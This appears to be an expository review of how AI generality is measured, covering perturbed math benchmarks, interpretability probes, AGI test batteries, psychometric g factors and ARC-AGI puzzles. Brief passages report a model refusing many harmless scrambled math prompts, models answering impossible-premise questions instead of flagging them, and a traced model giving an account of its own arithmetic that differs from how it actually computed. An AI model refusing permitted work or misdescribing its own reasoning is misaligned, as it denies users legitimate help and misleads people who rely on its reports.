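Some of the clauses that Mirzadeh and colleagues meant to be irrelevant may not have been. Apple didn't release those questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 clauses, and GPT-5.5 removed those that might reasonably affect the answer, leaving 117. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. With all 945 clauses, the models' accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. With only the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

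This shows that current models can ignore a clause that plainly doesn't matter. It doesn't show that all the other clauses were fair reasons for a different answer, because a language model classified which ones were ambiguous. If language models share a tendency to use every number in a question, the filter will have removed the questions that expose it. The second model that checked the clauses kept 36% of them and GPT-5.5 kept only 12%, so their classifications often differed. Few adults would subtract the small kiwis, and giving the same clauses to people would be a better test of which ones are ambiguous.

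In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways and at five levels of severity, producing 4,473 questions. The table gives four models' scores, in per cent, on the original problems and four of the seven kinds of altered question. The scores in every row except the first give more weight to heavily altered questions.

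| Version of the question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Reworded | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| With spelling errors and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| With irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| With conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Rewording and irrelevant sentences lowered the two stronger models' scores by less than three points. GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, lost 21 points to irrelevant sentences, as the 2024 results would suggest. Conflicting instructions, such as an order to disregard the problem, lowered every model's score, but this tests whose instructions a model follows more than whether it can solve the problem.

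Another of the seven alterations made the questions unanswerable. When essential information was missing, the models declined to answer or pointed out the problem 92–95% of the time. When the question had an impossible premise (a made-up example would be a girl who eats twelve of her ten apples), the three larger models did so only 7–8% of the time. They usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. Golsefid's instruction to finish with a numerical answer may have encouraged this, but the models received the same instruction with the incomplete questions and still usually declined or pointed out the problem. The smallest model, Phi-4-mini, caught 47% of the impossible premises, so being better at arithmetic doesn't seem to help.

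Tests with harder problems gave similar results. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, alternating the words of two problems, or writing the text back and forth across a grid. Each prompt included the rule, so the model had to decode the problem before solving it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts, which lowered its score but is little evidence of its mathematical ability. The five models with downloadable weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some kinds of scrambling.

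Almost nobody publishes contest problems in these forms, so the models can't have memorized the scrambled versions. But they may have memorized the originals, which came from the 2024 and 2025 contests, and a model that decoded a problem could then recall its answer. So the test is better evidence that the models could follow an unfamiliar decoding rule than that they could do the mathematics without recalling the answers.

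Two smaller results fit the same pattern. *INDUCTION* (2026) reports replacing the symbols in 30 logic problems with names like "Blorp". GPT-5.2 then solved 22 problems, up from 20, and Gemini 3 solved 10, down from 12. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found that three widely used models changed their answers on 28.8–45.1% of problems when names were swapped or "\$5" became "5 dollars". Those figures include answers that went from wrong to right, so the loss of accuracy must be smaller, but a model that had worked out the answers reliably would not change them so often.

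By 2026, the strongest models lost little or no accuracy when only the surface details of a question changed, while weaker models still lost a lot. The clear remaining weakness was in noticing when a question made no sense.

Even a perfect score on altered questions is limited evidence of reasoning. Someone could write a slot-filling chatbot that recognised the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates, picked out the names and numbers, and applied a stored formula to each. It would answer all 5,000 versions correctly, so the altered questions rule out stored answers but not stored procedures. A falling score doesn't prove that a model can't reason, either. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect such variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they reported no human scores for comparison.

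### Reading a model's internal states

Since behaviour leaves these possibilities open, some researchers look at the numbers inside the network. In a common method called probing, they train a small separate program, the probe, to predict some fact about the input from those numbers alone. If the probe succeeds, the numbers must contain information about that fact.

In an experiment described by Goldstein and Levinstein, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on move lists from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Its suggested moves were legal 99.99% of the time. When they trained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play and tested it on ordinary games, the figure was 99.98%, as Yetman reports, which memorized games can't explain. A probe also classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's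 internal numbers, with an error rate of 1.7%.

Probes can mislead because they can find information that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the fact it was trained to detect. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on Meta's first LLaMA model to separate true statements from false ones, and these were right 72–97% of the time. When the same statements were negated, some of the probes did worse than guessing, so those probes can't have been detecting truth.

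Researchers therefore also change the internal numbers that seem to stand for a fact and check whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues edited the Othello network's numbers for a square so that they stood for a white disc instead of a black one. The network then suggested moves that would be legal on the edited board, which means that it was using its record of the board.

### A network that stopped memorising

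The clearest case of a network moving from memorized answers to a rule comes from a very small transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

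The network soon answered nearly all of its training questions correctly and nearly all the others wrongly, as a lookup table would. The researchers kept training it on the same questions, and after thousands more rounds, its accuracy on questions it had never seen rose to almost 100%.

They then worked out the rule it had found. It treats each number as a position on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past the top of the circle subtracts 113 automatically. For each possible answer $c$ to the question $a + b$, the network computes something close to

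$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the correct remainder. Here $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the positions wrap around the circle. With $k = 1$, the answers next to the correct one would score 0.998, which is too close to be safe. The network uses several values of $k$ and adds up the results, so the correct answer stands out. When Nanda and colleagues removed these waves from the network's calculations, it failed, and when they removed everything else, it still worked.

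Training also favored small parameters. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger parameters than one rule does, which helps explain why the rule eventually replaced the table. So a network can switch from a lookup table to a rule while its score on the training questions barely changes. But this network's rule covered only one operation with one divisor, so the network remained narrow.

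### Tracing a full-sized model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers short prompts. They replaced parts of the model with components that each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6, and tracked which components affected which others.

One prompt required the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The components for Dallas activated components for Texas, and these, together with the ones for capitals, led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas components with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had combined two facts in a way nobody had planned, rather than recalling "Austin" as a word that often occurs near "Dallas" and "capital".

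To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the total at about 92. The other handled only the last digits and had, in effect, a stored entry for "6 plus 9 ends in 5". Together they gave 95. Part of the method is a lookup table, but a small one, like the single-digit sums that children memorize. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. A model's explanation of its own reasoning is therefore not reliable evidence of how it reached an answer.

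Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation of the model's behavior for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the prompts were short. They studied a substitute model that doesn't match the original perfectly. The successful traces show that the model sometimes combines facts and sometimes uses general methods, but they can't show how often it does either.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

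Accurate prediction over a whole subject doesn't guarantee that a model has found the rule behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their next positions well. They then trained it a little further, on a small amount of data, to give the force acting on a planet. Under Newton's law of gravitation, this force is

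$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A model that had based its predictions on this law should have needed very little help.

The model predicted the wrong forces. When the researchers used software to find the formula that best described them, the result looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. It's possible to extend an orbit without knowing the force behind it, because knowing the shape of the ellipse is enough. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. The model had apparently learned something useful for continuing orbits that didn't carry over to a new question about the same planets.

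They got a related result with Othello. After further training to print the board, their models often printed a wrong one, but it usually allowed the same legal moves as the real board. This qualifies the earlier result but doesn't contradict it, because a network can hold a good deal of information about the board and still generalise mainly from what it needs to predict the next move.

The planetary model was small and trained only on orbits, so its failure is weak evidence about language models trained on physics textbooks. The failure does show that a model's success on its training task, even on unseen cases, isn't enough to predict how well it will do on a different task that depends on the same facts.

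### What the architecture settles

Millière and Buckner argue that describing a language model's training goal or its arithmetic does not explain how it produces a particular answer. They therefore reject the argument some people make that a model can't reason because it only predicts the next word or only multiplies lists of numbers.

Friedman and colleagues worked out how to construct a transformer that runs ELIZA. Its layers match a sentence against the script's patterns, choose the highest-ranked match and copy the right words into the reply, so the result would be a scripted chatbot built from the same kind of network as a language model. The researchers also trained transformers on made-up ELIZA conversations. These models quickly learned to choose the right rule but had more trouble copying long phrases exactly and retrieving stored remarks at the right time. To track which template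 came next, they tended to rely on their own earlier replies, whereas a program would normally keep a counter.

The same architecture can therefore follow a script, look up sums in a table, or apply a rule to sums it was never shown. Knowing that a system is a transformer isn't enough to tell whether it has general ability.

### Two philosophical readings

Millière and Buckner conclude that memorisation can't account for everything language models do. They think models can blend patterns from their training data into new text, and note that a long line of empiricist philosophers has seen flexible copying of abstract patterns as a possible basis for intelligence. They also warn that a high benchmark score may come from memorised patterns, and that a mistake doesn't prove an ability is missing, just as a slip of the tongue doesn't prove that someone can't speak the language.

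Yetman argues, more specifically, that language models work through representations at least some of the time, though he accepts that they sometimes just look things up. On his account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes the system's behaviour reliable across different circumstances, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The Texas components seem to qualify, since replacing them changes the answer in the expected way.

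He also explains why behaviour alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a driver named Maha collects her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may have a map in her head, or she may have tried every road, or taken every right turn and been lucky. Someone who knows only that she arrived can't tell which. Tests with altered questions have this weakness. Inspection can overcome it, but only for the behaviours that researchers have managed to trace.

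Yetman's conclusion seems well supported, but it concerns how models work, not how much they can do. The Othello network represents a board but can only play Othello. To bear on generality, an internal study has to show that a model uses the same machinery for different tasks, whereas scripts share very little between subjects. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of shared machinery. The component for "6 plus 9" also became active in a list of references, where the model could work out a journal's year of publication by adding the volume number to a starting date. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used largely the same components for smallness and opposites each time. The proportion of components shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

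## Batteries of many different abilities

Researchers have traced only a small part of what any language model does internally, so they more often measure a system's breadth by giving it many kinds of task and scoring each one. Psychologists test people the same way, with sets of tests called batteries, and several groups have adapted these for AI.

### Why people's scores go together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that one underlying ability, which he called *g*, for general intelligence, contributes to all of them. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many test batteries and populations. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, and *g* calculated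 from one battery correlates at more than 0.95 with *g* calculated from another.

Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that every test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate simply because any two tests share some of them. Another explanation is that developing one ability helps develop others. Reading builds vocabulary, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

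Whichever explanation is right, a psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a few tests, because someone who does well at vocabulary and mental arithmetic will probably be above average at logic puzzles too. The same inference can fail badly for a machine. A person who could multiply eight-digit numbers in their head would probably be good at other things, but a calculator can do nothing else. Testers of AI therefore have to check each ability separately.

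### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities to test from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's co-authors, helped develop the theory.

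The paper scores AI systems on ten broad domains worth 10 points each, and it counts a total of 100% as AGI. The table shows one example task from each domain and the paper's scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
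| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about buying pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a list of conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
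| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" rhymes with "gref" | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Choose the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The domain of on-the-spot reasoning, which has five parts, shows how they reached these numbers. Deduction is worth 2 points, and a typical question lists who knows whom and asks which person must be from Shanghai. Induction, finding the rule behind a pattern, is worth 4. Theory of mind is worth 2, and one question describes a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and asks whether a shopper who picks it up is likely to know about the mould. Planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. Hendrycks and colleagues test adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice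 was right. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, a total of 7 out of 10.

The list describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system on each kind, using the best available tests, and award the points. This makes the list harder to train for than a published benchmark, and a grader can reword a question if contamination seems likely. But it also makes the totals depend on judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different scores.

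GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from the visual and auditory domains and from working-memory tasks with images or sound. GPT-4 could do none of these tasks in the form tested, so a large part of the gain came from handling more kinds of tasks.

GPT-5's total also depends on weighting all ten domains equally. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues call equal weights one reasonable choice among many, which they made to prioritize breadth.

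### Memory and workarounds

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn and retain new information. The tasks include summarising the end of a novel the user shared yesterday, and laying out a balance sheet in a format the user explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the models to people with amnesia, because the models have to relearn the context in every interaction.

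Developers work around this by putting large amounts of old material back into the prompt, using the model's working memory in place of long-term storage. They also connect models to search engines to reduce made-up answers, such as a description of Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, where he never fought. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality.

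That seems too harsh if the workaround works. Someone who forgets appointments but keeps a diary still turns up on time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring the intelligence of a literate person forbidden to write anything down. Hendrycks and colleagues also make a better, practical objection, which is that long prompts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A tester can check the last point directly by giving the system a task that lasts for weeks.

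The totals are for systems that are now out of date. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A week later, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's published results, which covered mathematics, software, science and computer use, with many proposed tests of general intelligence, and found that nobody had run some of those tests on it.

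The AGI Society also points out that a battery has to test the same system throughout. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra had only formalised and checked it, so adding it to GPT-6 Astra's record would credit one system with another's ability.

### The jagged profile

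GPT-5's ten scores range from 0 to 10. Researchers call this pattern a jagged profile, meaning that abilities are far above human level in some areas and below it in others. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are narrower than well-educated people overall but much better at some specific tasks.

Many other researchers have reached the same conclusion. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. The same kinds of system had trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work.

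A system's profile of abilities looks jagged only in comparison with another profile. People find counting objects easy and Olympiad problems hard, so a system with the opposite strengths seems strange. It could be just as broad as a person, with different strengths and weaknesses. Generality depends on how severe the weaknesses are. A system that is only average at counting objects has an uneven profile, but one that can't store anything new will fail at a whole class of tasks.

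### The objection to averaging

An average can hide such a gap. If a system scores 100% in nine of the ten domains and 0% in long-term memory storage, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of its scores is 90%. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one of the scores is 0%.

Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn against relying on their total, and recommend publishing a system's full profile alongside it. Fourati (2025) proposes a different total in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, arguing that high scores in some domains shouldn't fully make up for failure in another because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning requires working memory, for example, and learning requires long-term storage.

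His measure uses a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and $p$ sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati calculates $M_p$ for all values of $p$ between −1 and 1 and takes the average of the results. The table shows some of the steps, in per cent.

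| System | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues do, but its geometric mean is 16%. By the geometric mean, GPT-5 is less than a quarter of the way to AGI instead of more than halfway. If its storage score rose from 0 to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

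GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, since one of its scores is 0. It comes out at 16 because Fourati replaces every 0 with one millionth of the full score, so that the formula still works when $p$ is negative. If the replacement were a thousand times smaller, the mean would be about 8.

The measure can also give a higher score to a system that few people would call more general. The system with nine perfect domains and no long-term storage would get about 38%. A system that scored 40% in every domain would get 40%, although it would be far worse in nine of the ten domains.

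Treating every domain as essential can give absurd results. Someone deaf from birth would fail almost all the auditory tasks, so a geometric mean would put their general intelligence at or near zero. Someone who can't form new memories, however, would struggle with most jobs. Whether a gap is disabling depends on how many other tasks need the missing ability, and a formula that treats all ten domains alike can't account for that.

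Fourati also argues that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a hard benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because the percentages come from unrelated scales, and a different hard benchmark would have given a different number.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide cognition into ten faculties instead of using a single total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and would measure it separately.

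Their test has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning they are unpublished so that no model can train on them, and an independent party should check them. They should also vary in format and in how hard people find them. Next, the adults in the baseline sample do the same tasks. Finally, testers calculate what share of these adults the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentages.

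Burnell and colleagues give three examples of what a profile could show. A system below the median adult on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample on everything the tests cover.

To meet the second standard, an AI would have to do something that most people can't. Half of all adults beat the median on any one faculty, but far fewer do so on all ten. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only 1 person in 11 would be above the median on everything. A single factor would then account for 55% of the variation in scores, which is within the usual range for people.

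Tools complicate the comparison between AI systems and people. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But if a system can search the internet, a test of what it remembers about history will measure how well it searches instead. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving people the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't isolate memory. Testers will have to decide for each task whether to allow tools.

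The framework has not yet produced a profile of a real system. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three made-up profiles, because good tests don't exist for half the faculties. In March 2026 they launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and planned to announce the results on June 1. One entry, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), tested metacognition in seven models with 100 items, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58. To turn that score into a percentile, testers would need people's scores on the same items.

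*AwarenessBench* (2026) includes that kind of comparison, though with different categories. It covers 13 cognitive functions and compares language models with three groups of people who have at least secondary education. The best model beat all three groups on nine functions. Even the lowest-scoring group did better than the median model by 18.1% in metacognition and 50.6% in self-awareness.

*AwarenessBench* also reports that people's scores were much closer together than models' scores. The gap between the highest and lowest score on a function averaged 9.44 for the human groups and 45.27 for the models. But the human figure compares three group averages, while the model figure compares individual models, some of them weak. Averaging hides differences within a group, so individual people must vary more than 9.44 suggests. The figures also describe differences between models, so they are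 no evidence of how jagged any one model is.

### Do models have a *g* factor?

If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, they may have something like *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, tests this by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because developers stop reporting scores on old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

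He used principal component analysis. This method first rescales the benchmarks so that scores vary equally on each, then finds the weighted total that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If there are $K$ benchmarks and every pair correlates at $r$, that total captures a share of

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

of the variation. With five unrelated benchmarks ($r = 0$) the share is 20%, and if they all rank the models in exactly the same way ($r = 1$) it is 100%. Krakauer found 90%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. The weights were nearly equal, so his "G" is close to a model's average score.

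This is well above the 40–60% for people, though part of the gap comes from having only five tests. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.5 gives 60% with five tests and 52.5% with twenty.

Time also inflates the figure, because later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. He also analysed models from the same period together.

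| Models compared on the five benchmarks | Number of models | Share captured by the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 19 | 90% |
| All models, with the time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the benchmarks still share a common factor after controlling for time. All ten correlations between them stayed positive, and a test against randomly shuffled scores made chance a very unlikely explanation.

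The last two rows are the "rise and fall" of the title. Krakauer thinks that in 2023 developers were all training larger models on more data, and that their models then diverged as they began to specialise in areas such as coding and step-by-step reasoning. That is plausible, but seven models in each period are too few to be confident that the share fell. The earlier period also lasted 13 months, so some of its 92% may still be due to models improving quickly during that time. Differences between scores also shrink as models get close to full marks on a benchmark, which can lower the correlations without any specialisation.

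Krakauer has even less data for models released since September 2024. With four models and four benchmarks, the share was 64%, and there was a hint of a second factor that separated mathematical reasoning from recall, though he says he can't confirm it statistically.

One of Krakauer's conclusions looks like a product of his method. After removing the common factor, he found that 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, and inferred a trade-off between abilities. But if you subtract each model's average from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. With five equally weighted benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. We would therefore expect negative correlations even if there were no trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition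 mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

### What a common factor means in a machine

Krakauer writes that "in strictly psychometric terms" AI models exhibit general intelligence. This is true if the phrase means only that their scores on different tests correlate. But the correlation doesn't show that any of the models is general, because a common factor describes how test-takers differ, not how much each of them can do. If twenty calculators, some well made and some faulty, were tested on addition, multiplication and square roots, the good ones would do well on all three tests and the bad ones badly. The common factor would be very strong, yet every calculator would still be narrow. Twenty equally broad systems with different specialities might have no common factor.

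The method also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 0 for long-term memory storage. If all 39 models had taken that test and scored 0, the analyst would have to leave it out because the scores didn't vary, and the common factor would look just as strong.

In people, *g* lets psychologists predict abilities they haven't tested. It does this well partly because people have similar brains and learn most abilities over many years in broadly similar ways. Models have much in common too, since most are transformers trained on overlapping text. But developers also train them to do well on particular benchmarks, and can add or leave out an ability, such as image recognition, without affecting the rest. Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between coding scores and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge. He had few models to compare, but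 if the correlation is really that low, one score is useless for predicting the other.

His results agree fairly well with a larger study that he cites. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a common factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They called it general achievement instead of general intelligence because it resembled what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill that a person has built up. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Models trained on much the same text would probably share a factor for learned knowledge even if they could not solve problems unlike any in that text.

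## Tests with unfamiliar problems

Researchers have to invent new problems to test whether a model can solve ones unlike any in its training text. François Chollet argued for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), and published with it a set of puzzles that has become the best-known test of this kind.

### Buying skill

Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase it as much as they like by writing rules by hand or training a program on enormous amounts of data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019 after about 45,000 years of practice against itself. If a professional player has practised for 10,000 hours, the program needed roughly 40,000 times as much, a difference that a test counting only wins does not measure.

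He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, his measure is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

- **Skill** is how well the system ends up doing the task.
- **Difficulty** is how far the task goes beyond what the system practised on. Repeating a practised question counts for nothing.
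- **Priors** are the relevant knowledge the system had before it met the task, including any rules that its developers wrote.
- **Experience** is the relevant information it received while learning the task.

Legg and Hutter's measure does not depend on how an agent acquired its abilities, while Chollet's gives a lower score to skill that relies on more built-in knowledge or training. Block's imaginary machine converses perfectly, but its programmers stored every reply beforehand, so it would score low on Chollet's measure.

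Chollet's full formula measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of computer programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it can't be computed exactly. A practical test can instead try to keep priors and experience the same for everyone who takes it. It gives everyone the same few examples and uses tasks that need only knowledge everyone already has. The tasks must also be new to the system's developers. Otherwise the developers could work out a method and build it in, and the score would reflect their intelligence rather than the system's.

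### An example puzzle

Chollet's puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, after their original name, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style, with letters for colours and dots for empty cells.

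```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
Input     Output     Input     Output     Input     Output
B B . .   R R . .    G . . .   . . . .    . . . B   ?
B . . .   R . . .    . . Y Y   . . G G    R . . .
. . . R   . . . .    . . Y Y   . . G G    R R . .
. . . .   . . . .    . . . .   . . . .    R . . .
```

In the first example, the blue shape turns red and the single red cell disappears. In the second, the yellow shape turns green. In both, the large shape takes the colour of the single cell, which then disappears. A rule that blue always becomes red would fit the first example but would not explain the second, which has no blue. In the test grid, the single cell is blue, so the red shape turns blue.

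```
. . . .
B . . .
B B . .
B . . .
```

The colours have swapped roles since the first example, so a solver who had memorised "blue becomes red" would get the answer wrong. Solving the puzzle requires the idea of an object made of touching cells and some idea of size, but no language or school knowledge. Psychologists call such ideas core knowledge because people seem to have them from infancy.

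One stored formula could answer every version of a *GSM-Symbolic* question, but in ARC-AGI-1 every task has its own rule.

### How ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 fell

ARC-AGI-1 tasks use grids of up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format, but its rules have more steps or require working out what a symbol in the grid stands for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs both tests. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

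The foundation often says that people can solve 100% of its tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains the basis for this. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. So somebody without training can solve each task, but a typical person wouldn't solve them all.

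The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved only about 20% of the private tasks by trying combinations of handwritten grid operations until one fitted the examples. Ordinary language models also did poorly, and scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

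The foundation suspects that models did well partly by practising on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve thousands of them, check the answers with software, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few test tasks would differ much from one in the training data. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. Those are ARC's number codes for colours, and the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes.

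This shows that the model's training data included ARC data, which is unsurprising because people have discussed the public puzzles online since 2019. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on them deliberately, and the foundation acknowledges that the exposure may have been incidental.

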